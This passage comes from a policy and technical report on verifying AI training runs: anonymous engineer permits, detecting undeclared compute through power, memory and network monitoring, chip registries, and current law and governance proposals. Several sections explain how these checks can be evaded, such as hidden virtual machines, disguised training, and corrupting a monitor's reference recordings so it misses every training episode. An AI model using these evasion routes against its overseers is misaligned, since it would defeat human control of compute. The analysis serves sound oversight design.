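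Hiding the engineer is more realistic. Five developers with 300 permit holders each would have 1,500 holders between them, which gives 10.6 bits of anonymity, and naming the developer removes only 2.3 of these. Anonymity depends on the number of permit holders, not the number of staff. The issuer therefore faces a trade-off, because each additional holder makes the others harder to identify but is also another person who could lend or lose a credential.

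Repeated runs can also shrink the set. Suppose an investigator knows that one person approved every run in a project, and attendance records show that a random half of the 300 holders were at work for each one. After five runs, about ten candidates would remain on average, and after eight, about two. Changing the issuer's keys can also shrink the set. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists changes to the credential service's keys among the ways to identify users. If the issuer in the example changed its key every week and staff renewed their credentials evenly over the quarter, each key would cover only about 23 people.

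Evaluators may need anonymity for a different reason. A tester who reports that a model failed might fear a lawsuit, the loss of future access, or pressure from a government. Signing as one of 200 accredited testers would help, but the developer usually knows which organisation ran the test, having arranged its access. If six people there worked on the test, the signer is hidden among those six rather than all 200, which leaves about 2.6 bits of anonymity.

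A panel vote could offer more protection. If five of nine reviewers vote to fail a model and the organisation publishes the count, any of 126 combinations of reviewers could have cast those five votes. But if all nine vote to fail it, the count reveals how each of them voted. To avoid this, the organisation could have a TEE count the votes and publish only "pass" or "fail". This makes it harder to single out one reviewer, but doesn't protect against pressure on the whole panel.

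### Lent, coerced, reused and withdrawn permits

An anonymous credential that works on any device is easy to lend or steal. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this with Apple's tokens in *Too Private to Tell*. They used up one Mac's allowance, and Apple's servers blocked it. When they copied in tokens from a second Mac, the blocked machine worked again, and its requests counted against the second Mac's allowance. To steal the tokens, malware needed only an ordinary user's rights and a click on "Allow". The victim would see a message that the service was unavailable, which looks like an ordinary fault, and would have no way to cancel the tokens.

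Apple responded by moving the tokens to a better protected store, but Zhou and colleagues say that attackers could still get at them, for example by reading the computer's memory. They conclude that a credential has to be cryptographically bound to its rightful user. In the training protocol, the secret k never leaves the engineer's security chip, which prevents this kind of copying. An engineer can still choose to approve a run for an outsider, but the run would also need the developer's commitment and attested servers. The public list helps engineers detect theft, because they can calculate their own serial numbers for the quarter and check it for any they did not use, without revealing which ones are theirs.

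Coercion is harder to deal with, because an engineer who approves a run under threat produces the same proof as a willing one. The evaluator could require approval from two people. Each proof would include a pseudonym derived from k and R, so two approvals from the same person would have the same pseudonym. If each engineer independently had a 5% chance of giving in, the chance that both did would be 1 in 400. Two engineers with the same manager are not independent, so the second should come from another part of the company.

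A day's wait between approval and launch would give a coerced engineer time to cancel anonymously, using a second proof from the same k. Anyone who can make the engineer's chip recalculate old serial numbers can compare them with the public list and learn which past runs the engineer approved. To prevent this, the chip should delete k at the end of each quarter and generate a new one.

Making a permit single-use also requires a reliable check for reuse. Dittmar and colleagues restored one of Apple's one-time tokens from a backup after using it, and the servers accepted the same token between two and five times before rejecting it. They restarted the computer between attempts to rule out an open connection as the cause. Keeping a shared list of used tokens up to date is hard for a service with millions of users, but easy for a regulator that approves a few runs a week.

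Attestation reports also need protection against reuse. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's reports contained nothing specific to the user's connection, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have saved its report and keys and used them to impersonate the service indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random value from each connection in the report. In the training protocol, r serves the same purpose.

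Crashes complicate the single-use rule. A 35-day run on 10,000 chips will probably crash and restart several times, and the developer shouldn't need a new permit each time. But if the launcher accepts any restart, the developer could restart the run on one cluster while continuing it on another, training two models with one permit. The evaluator therefore has to approve each restart and confirm that it continues from the latest recorded checkpoint and that the previous session has ended.

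The same mechanism can handle the regulator withdrawing permission on day 20. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol for people, organisations and AI agents. At every use, the protocol checks the permission's current status and reserves part of the holder's allowance, and only then issues a single-use credential. For training, the launcher could ask the evaluator once a day for permission to continue, quoting R. Tying these renewals to the run instead of the engineer lets the engineer leave the company without stopping the run. It also avoids 35 further proofs whose timing might reveal who sent them.

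With daily renewal, if the evaluator's service failed for a day and the launcher stopped, the developer would lose 240,000 chip-hours, worth $480,000 at an assumed $2 each. A grace period would reduce that risk but would also let a prohibited run continue for longer. Daily renewal also wouldn't stop the developer from copying the latest checkpoint and continuing the run on undeclared machines. To prevent this, the launcher would have to encrypt checkpoints so that only a launcher with current permission could read them. Few developers would willingly give a regulator that much control over their weights.

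### Who should be able to learn the name

If a run turns out to be illegal, the evaluator has a valid proof that somebody approved it but doesn't know who. One view is that nobody should ever be able to identify the approver from the proof, because a thief or a later government could misuse any key that reveals names, such as the one used in group signatures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more generally that privacy technology could make compute governance less useful for surveillance, and so for concentrating power.

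The regulator could still penalise an engineer who stays permanently anonymous. As with EPID's revocation lists, it could require future applicants to prove that their old secret did not produce the serial number from an illegal run. The engineer who started that run would then lose the right to start others. But that is a weak penalty for somebody who knowingly started a dangerous run, or for a tester who took a bribe to pass an unsafe model.

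A compromise is to let a court or a group of trustees recover the name. The engineer's proof would include the encrypted name and show that it matches the credential. Five trustees, perhaps including a judge and a staff representative, would each hold a share of the decryption key, and any three could together decrypt the name. If each trustee had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. The advantage shrinks if one government can pressure all five.

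The trustees could also use the system secretly. Shiina and colleagues designed a disclosure log that could partly prevent this. Software holding the shares could release a name only after recording the recipient and the reason in a log that engineers can read. Shiina and colleagues also tie their software to the key of one log, so the operator cannot record a disclosure there and show users a different log. The log would help only if the shares never left the protected hardware.

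Even a correct name identifies only the owner of the credential. It does not show whether that person acted willingly, lent the credential or followed a manager's order. A court would need other evidence before holding the engineer responsible.

Naming the organisation while keeping the individual anonymous avoids much of this difficulty. Banks already have to establish who their customers are, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. The provider knows from the order how much computing power a customer wants, so it can identify large customers without seeing their code or data. It can't easily verify what they say they will use the chips for, especially if they run their work in a TEE, but attestation could provide that evidence.

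The regulator could then fine the developer or withdraw its licence without knowing which engineer started the run. A court that needed the name could order the developer to search its own records, so the permit would not need a decryption key. This arrangement is the best fit for training runs, because the organisation gives up very little anonymity and is usually the party that decided to do the training. It is weakest when a developer destroys its records or blames a junior employee. Requiring two approvals from different parts of the company would make it less convincing to blame one employee.

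The choice is harder for safety testers, because their organisation may itself be under pressure to reveal who failed a model, which makes ordinary staff records a danger to them. Naming the testing organisation but keeping individual votes out of its records would protect them better, but investigators would then have no records to identify a tester who took a bribe. A quorum of trustees from outside both companies could identify the tester instead, if the testers trusted it more than their employer.

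## Computing that is never declared

Suppose the developer in the running example has attested its 1,250 servers, proved how it trained the model and passed the safety test, all with genuine evidence. It could still have trained a second model, because each proof covers only a run that the developer chose to declare. To rule out a second model, the evaluator needs completeness, which in practice means an upper limit on how much computing the developer could have left undeclared.

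Even attested machines can do undeclared work. Gloria Z points out that protected virtual machines cannot see one another, so the operator could start a second one on the same server while the first one's attestation stayed valid. The developer's records might show every GPU fully occupied with permitted work while 1% of the computing went elsewhere. On 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, 1% adds up quickly:

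10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations a second

10^17 × 86,400 seconds × 100 days = 8.6×10^23 operations

That total is roughly 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty. The calculation assumes the GPUs run continuously at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the total after 100 days is 3.5×10^23, and reaching 10^24 takes 289 days instead of 116. Whether a hidden 1% matters also depends on the limit. Even at full speed, the same hidden share would need nine and a half years to match the declared run of 3×10^25 operations.

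An evaluator has to find an undeclared cluster before it can check what the cluster did, whereas with declared chips it knows where to look and has to find out what hidden work they ran. A developer could also split hidden work between the two and stay under the limit in both places, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall one.

### Accounting for known chips

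In compute accounting, the evaluator estimates how much work a data centre's chips did, or could have done, and subtracts what the declared jobs needed. The remainder is the most work the developer could have hidden. The calculation can use several kinds of evidence, and a chip registry can extend it beyond the declared data centres.

| Evidence | What it can miss | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
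| Attestation from every chip | A second job on an attested machine | The identity of each chip and the software it runs |
| Operation counters | Work on chips with altered counters | Details of the calculations, sometimes including secrets |
| Memory challenges | Jobs small enough for the spare memory | How much memory the declared model uses |
| Network records | Training that stays on the internal network | When customers use the service, and how much |
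| Power records | Work that needs little energy per operation | The type of work and, with fine measurements, the model's design |
| Chip registry | Chips that never entered it | Who owns how many chips, and where |

Attestation from every chip would be enough to detect undeclared computing if each chip could start only with software that recorded all its jobs. Baker and colleagues outline such a system, in which the developer could not skip or delete records. They list one problem as unsolved: the software would still have to recognise weights and data that the developer had tried to disguise.

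Operation counters avoid that problem because they count the work whatever the program is. If the counters showed 3.2×10^25 operations and the developer had declared 3×10^25, the evaluator would need to account for the other 2×10^24. Ansari considers today's counters the weakest option against cheating, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small metering circuits across the chip, each using up a licensed allowance as the chip works. Together, the circuits would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be four more years before enough chips had them. Counters also pose a privacy risk, which is why NVIDIA turns them off in full protected mode.

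In a memory challenge, the evaluator has a GPU run a quick calculation on randomly chosen parts of the weights it is supposed to hold. A GPU that had moved the weights out to make room for another model could not fetch them back in time. If the declared weights fill 70 of a GPU's 80 GB, only 10 GB is left for anything else. But full memory does not show what the processor does between challenges. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) therefore combines memory measurements with timed tasks that occupy the processor, for use when the evaluator trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer.

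These tasks are useful only if they occupy nearly all of the capacity. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a scheme that accounts for over 95% of the computation, leaving a developer at most 5% for secret work. In the example cluster, 5% is equivalent to 500 GPUs, which could perform 10^24 operations in 23 days at full speed.

Recording network traffic is cheapest at the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the recording half of the sealed-room design, which hashes all traffic entering or leaving a cluster. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates the upfront cost of taps at this boundary at less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. With these taps, the evaluator might notice a dataset arriving or weights leaving, but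 it would not see the training itself.

### Power as evidence of hidden work

GPUs report their own power use, but the operator's software reads those figures and could replace them with a recording of permitted work. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring power with its own equipment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an H200 GPU. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. When they disguised the training, a classifier prepared for other disguises still caught at least 99% of it in most tests. In the hardest test it caught 48–88%, depending on the model, and an extra check raised that to at least 98%.

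A meter on the whole building would be easier to install than one on each GPU. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported one that October, using simulated data. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm, and a meter that takes two readings a second can follow it.

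The method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. It raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods without a main training run, which would be about three a day. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing. The method detects training by its rhythm, so it could miss training that lacks one and could flag other rhythmic work as training.

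Power is much less informative about how much computing took place. On an A100 GPU, the energy for one operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mostly depending on the number format, so one joule could supply about 50 billion operations or more than a trillion. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could go undetected by a power meter if the evaluator had already confirmed the format of the declared work. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the GPU could do in that format, because hidden work could use a faster one. In a demonstration, they hid work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity without using more energy than a run with no hidden work might have.

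The worst case fell to 5.9% only if the evaluator repeated the declared work on its own hardware, knew the clock speed at which the developer's chips had run, and the hidden work resembled one of two measured types. No method ready for use can yet establish that clock speed. If the 5.9% applied to the whole cluster, the developer could still reach 10^24 operations in 20 days.

### Comparing a GPU with its declaration

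*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a November experiment that looked for any departure from the declared work, an approach that needs no examples of forbidden work to learn from. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson also recorded undisguised training, training disguised in five general ways, and non-AI calculations.

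A program learned the normal pattern only from recordings of declared work. It then scored each later five-second window by how unusual it looked. The threshold for a suspicious score was set using separate recordings of declared work. An alarm began when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Five-second windows of training, open or disguised | At least 99.9% flagged |
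| 188 episodes of training mixed into declared work, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes | All detected, typically within 3 seconds |
| Windows of declared text generation | 0.6% flagged |
| Windows of declared idling | 0.1% flagged |
| False alarms in 8.8 hours of declared work | 1 |

At a rate of one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day, so the evaluator could investigate only the GPUs that stayed in alarm. The rate for a busy service is uncertain, because the GPU tested was busy for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. There were no alarms in those 28 minutes, but so short a test cannot rule out a rate of six an hour.

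The method depends on complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out idling altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the evaluator would notice the problem. A more dangerous failure occurred when idling was missing from the recordings the program used to learn what was normal, but present in those used to set the threshold. Idling then looked so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. An operator could cause a similar failure by secretly training a model while the evaluator was making the recordings.

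The evaluator should therefore supervise the recordings and occasionally run some known training as a test. The working monitor flagged all of the open training, while the one that had silently failed flagged only 0.17% of it. Passing this test does not prove that the monitor works, because it could still miss training that is harder to spot. The recordings should also span several days, because in a separate check, a monitor using a reference made from a few minutes of text generation wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

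An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time the GPU was doing non-AI calculations, so a developer would have to declare even its maintenance programs. A commercial service runs many models under changing demand, and Kimpson did not test how much more recording that would require. The disguises were not tailored to this monitor, so the detection rate against a determined cheat could be lower.

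### Finding undeclared chips

A meter or a tap is no help with a cluster the evaluator doesn't know about. The most direct remedy is a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips. Suppose a registry lists two million chips and somebody has moved 10,000 of them, or 0.5%, to a secret site. Inspecting 600 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the secret site had only 100 chips, the chance would be 3%.

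The sample can include only registered chips. Inspectors would have to trace chips sold before the registry began, and someone would have to confirm that chips listed as destroyed had been destroyed. Baker and colleagues might exempt owners of small quantities. This would spare ordinary users but leave a gap if one organisation could combine many small holdings.

Remote location checks could reduce the number of visits. Timing a chip's signed reply, as in the anonymous permit example, can confirm which region the chip is in, but not which building. Older chips may lack a suitable signing key, and a thief who has extracted a key can send the reply from another location.

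The evaluator can also search for the buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would see that demand, but other large users look much the same. A site that generates its own power would not appear in the company's records. Satellite images and power records work better together, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity. At the same rate, 100 H100s would draw only about 100 kilowatts, so finding them this way would be much harder.

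### Six layers of verification

Every method has gaps, so Baker and colleagues propose combining methods in six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, would cover every way of cheating.

| Layer | Hidden work on declared chips | Undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of everything they run | Chips refuse to run unapproved work |
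| Network taps | Traffic does not match the declared work | Servers refuse unapproved work, or inspectors track the chips |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Power use or running time does not match the declared work | Inspectors track the chips, or servers refuse unapproved work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report it | Staff or suppliers report it |
| Interviews | Staff give it away or contradict one another | Staff give it away or contradict one another |
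| National intelligence | Agencies learn of it from informants, intercepted messages or hacking | Agencies learn of it in the same ways |

They call the layers "largely independent", and the chance of missing a violation depends heavily on whether that is true. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of missing a violation and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it 0.07% of the time. If the layers failed in pairs, there would in effect be only three, and the figure would be 2.7%.

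The three technical layers for detecting hidden work on declared chips use different evidence, so a stolen signing key, for example, would not change a power reading. However, taps and sensors both need tamper-resistant equipment and trusted computers to analyse the results, so a flaw in a shared design could defeat both. The layers can also interfere with one another. NVIDIA's newer protected modes encrypt the traffic between GPUs, and a tap on that traffic is then useful only if the evaluator has the key.

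The technical layers are less independent for undeclared clusters, because taps and sensors cannot detect a cluster they are not attached to. These layers therefore rely on chip tracking and on servers that refuse unapproved work. Chips with built-in restrictions would help only after someone had found the factories and the older chips that lack these restrictions. Baker and colleagues accept that this makes the restrictions only partly redundant with other layers.

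The three layers that rely on people would also all be weaker against a small project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential witnesses. A small, carefully vetted team would leave fewer people to report it, contradict one another or talk to a foreign agency. Baker and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI takes over more of the engineering. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages or break into computers, and they don't need the developer's cooperation.

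Some of the dependence between layers helps the evaluator. Tampering with thousands of chips takes people, any of whom might report it. Anyone building a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites would probably have to hire one of the few companies with experience of this, whose staff could also talk. But the technical layers still need a lot of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until that is done. A system set up soon would therefore depend mainly on people.

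Baker and colleagues designed the layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they accept that taps and sensors may miss a small share of undeclared work. The hidden 1% in Gloria Z's example is equivalent to 100 GPUs, well below that scale. Fully developed, the six layers could support a rule against secretly repeating the 3×10^25 run, but they could not reliably enforce a limit of 10^24 operations.

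## Proposals for verifiable compute governance and the objections to them

Governments already regulate AI by counting computing power. Ansari gives three reasons for targeting computing power rather than data or algorithms: large training runs need equipment and electricity that outsiders can detect, states can withhold the chips, and anyone can count operations. Current laws make little use of the methods described so far. Several groups have proposed going further but disagree about who should do the checking and who should be able to stop a run.

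### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer has to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The developer in the running example used 3×10^25 operations, so it would have to leave out two-thirds of them to appear exempt. The sampling methods described earlier could easily detect an understatement that large, but the law relies on the developer's own figure. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures or to find unreported runs.

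A US executive order of October 2023 similarly required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Federal rules now concentrate on who can use American chips.

The newest of these rules took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, wants to stop companies from getting round chip export limits by renting the chips in a third country (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its numbers. Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets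 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. At full speed, 750 chips like those in the example would perform 10^25 operations in 154 days.

The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading chips across several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule makes customer checks part of export control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter must resolve the matter before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule also covers remote access used to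 train models for the restricted companies. These are paperwork checks, and none of the accounts mentions a technical proof of which program ran.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing as a service, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such services.

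Congress is considering three more measures. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of tracking their location or the owner's inventory. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times reports in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that in mid-November the Trump administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed approved adding all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

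Before Congress acted on chip tracking, NVIDIA said on 30 November that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its tracking tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). An industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as a program that runs on the customer's servers, sends data to NVIDIA and, on newer chips, attests that the hardware is genuine. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

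NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the tool locates a chip to within 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, it could not reliably distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the data centres just across the border in Malaysia. It also doesn't show who is renting the chip.

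### Five proposals

The smallest change would be to give cloud companies more responsibility for checking their customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, would go beyond the bank-style identity checks described earlier. Cloud companies would also keep records of large customers' computing, check what type of work it was for and, like airlines, turn customers away when the law required it. From a customer's bill alone, a cloud company can calculate the most computing that customer could have done:

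chips × operations per second × seconds rented

If the chips in the example averaged 40% of full speed, the run would take 87 days, and the formula would give 7.5×10^25 operations, two and a half times the true figure. A bill can therefore show that a customer stayed under a limit, but a calculated total above the limit only justifies further investigation.

A customer could also keep the total at each provider below 10^25 operations by splitting a run between them, for example by renting 10,000 chips from each of four companies in turn for nine days. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, since each provider would see that the customer had enough chips for a very large run.

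The main attraction of oversight through providers is that most of the records already exist and only a few customers are large enough to matter. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Providers can already cut off a customer, though the law would have to settle when they must do so and how the customer could appeal. The provider needs the organisation's name but not the engineer's, so the scheme is compatible with the anonymous permit described earlier.

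Oversight by compute providers works less well when the developer and the provider are the same company, as at Google, or close partners. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that both would then gain from false reports. They recommend more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences for providers.

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, want verification so that countries can sell AI chips more widely. They compare today's AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers stayed away because they could not tell how far a car had been driven. As an equivalent of the odometer, they propose FlexHEG, a security processor in a tamper-proof case beside the AI chip. It could prove how much computing a model took, which tests the model passed and where the chip is, and it could also enforce limits. An exporter could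 then sell such chips abroad, along with models that run only on them.

Ammann and Dalrymple argue that companies will not develop this technology soon enough by themselves, and propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, the price of 750 H100s at $40,000 each. However, the technology is useful only if a chip's owner can't tamper with it, and the owner has years to try. Ammann and Dalrymple also dismiss purely cryptographic proofs because they require far too much computation for AI. FlashProve has since weakened that argument for checking a model's answers, but not for training.

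The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published their essay, has also made proposals. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether governments should ever slow AI down, but they argue that the option will not exist unless somebody prepares for it. They therefore looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger never came, and ruled out creating a regulator that would be easy to misuse. Their list includes faster development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other. IFP's full report adds that the United States should track chip sales and use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

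Fist and colleagues also discuss the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes much further. Under it, the United States and China would control the pace of AI together. The writer Scott Alexander sets out its rules for chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of each run, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. The chips would eventually contain software that lets either government halt them.

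The case for Plan A is that an unrestrained race would probably leave one company, or one government, with enormous power. Under the plan, all companies could build up to the same gradually rising limit, and they would have to publish their research so that others could catch up. Its planners predict about ten companies in three to six countries by 2035, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the planners, describes a collapse of the deal as a bigger danger than a secret project. However, publishing research would make a secret project more dangerous, because anyone with hidden chips could use that research too.

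The strictest of the five proposals, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt the development of more dangerous abilities until it could continue safely, but let people keep using today's AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The best reason for restricting training itself is that testing a model afterwards could be too late if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes.

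| Proposal | Who would verify | What they would verify | Who could stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues | Cloud companies | The customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of computing | The cloud company, under a regulator's rules |
| Ammann and Dalrymple | Anyone who trusts the chip's security processor | Computing used, tests passed, safeguards and location | The chip, if its rules include limits |
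| Fist and colleagues | Left open while the tools are developed | Left open | Left to a later decision |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Where the chips are, the size of runs and the code | Either government |
| MIRI's agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Where the chips are and that training stays within the limits | The coalition's members, under the treaty |

### Surveillance and the power to stop a run

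Critics of Plan A called it an Orwellian surveillance state. Alexander replies that its rules would fall on chip factories, data centres and large buyers, much as American rules on addictive medicines fall mainly on drug factories and pharmacies. Those rules annoy doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and nobody thinks the rules have created a dictatorship. An H100 costs about $40,000, which is too expensive for a personal laptop. By Plan A's estimate, training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

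Alexander concedes that the proposal has drawbacks. The chip industry would become one of the most heavily regulated. If production of consumer devices doubled, governments might have to tax the devices until manufacturers redesigned the chips. After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The reply is weaker where Alexander says that the Trump administration quietly adopted several stricter chip controls in January 2026, including customer checks and laboratory tests, and that Plan A's critics did not object. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes what appears to be the same rule. The rule's requirements were conditions for selling certain chips to China and Macau, not general duties for the industry.

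The comparison with medicines convincingly answers fears about watching ordinary people, but it is a weaker answer to fears that the power to stop a run will be abused. Ansari reports warnings that oppressive officials could misuse chip registries, and that large AI companies could influence any licensing system to keep out rivals and academic researchers. Governments can use this kind of power without a switch in the chip. By Alexander's account, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable and allowed it back only after the company promised more safeguards. A switch would act faster and could reach companies in other countries. Alexander also accepts that a less idealistic government could adopt Plan A's ban on open-weight models without the plan's duty to publish research.

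One safeguard, recommended by Heim and colleagues, is to separate the power to verify a training run from the power to stop it. A proof that a run used 3×10^25 operations is just as informative if the evaluator cannot halt the run. A government could still misuse what it learned, but a court or legislature could review a decision to stop a run before anyone acted on it.

### Whose switch it is

Countries that import chips also object that a remote switch would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over everyone else's computing. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. The November rule will not reassure these countries, because it applies to data centres anywhere that use chips covered by American export law.

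The usual reply is to share control. Some designs would require a majority of a group of governments to approve a large run, but none has been built. Plan A gives two governments the switch that halts the chips, and offers smaller powers a share of the computing if they join. Sharing the switch this way means accepting one of two risks. If either government can use it alone, one could disable the other's ordinary commercial services during a crisis. If both must agree, a government that is cheating could refuse to stop its own run.

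An agreement could avoid the problem by leaving out the switch. Each country would let the others verify its training runs but keep control of its own chips. A violation would lead to diplomatic or economic penalties, which are slower and less certain than a switch. Verification without a switch seems a more realistic basis for a treaty, since states have accepted inspections before.

### When better checks reveal more

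An article in War on the Rocks uses the history of nuclear test bans to argue that better verification of AI can make an agreement harder to reach. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The inspections would have helped to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also have been used for spying. The two sides settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

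The article considers a limited deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. To check a declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. AI tools that are better at detecting violations would also let a rival learn more from this extra information, including from records it had stored years before.

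Zero-knowledge proofs and TEEs partly address this objection because they can hide the weights and data, but they don't hide when the proofs arrive. In the anonymous permit protocol, for example, the evaluator would learn from daily renewals how many days each run lasted and, after a few years, how often the developer trained new models. The two sides could reduce this leakage by reporting in batches after a delay, but this would also delay the warning.

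The article proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that the inspected country should be able to confirm for itself what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise to ignore the rest. Cankaya's sealed room comes close to this because it releases only a short verdict and both sides see everything that leaves. The article acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether any system can achieve filterability against a determined state.

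The article also points out that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. If a country believes that a short lead in AI could become permanent, it has good reason to refuse even a perfectly private check. This is a serious problem for Plan A and for MIRI's agreement, because both depend on the leading country joining.

### More efficient algorithms and scattered training

A limit on operations becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model as capable as the one in the example would need 1.5×10^25 operations next year and 7.5×10^24 the year after, which is below the EU threshold. Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Some researchers want the EU to raise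 the threshold to 10^26, which would exempt less risky models but also more of the efficient ones.

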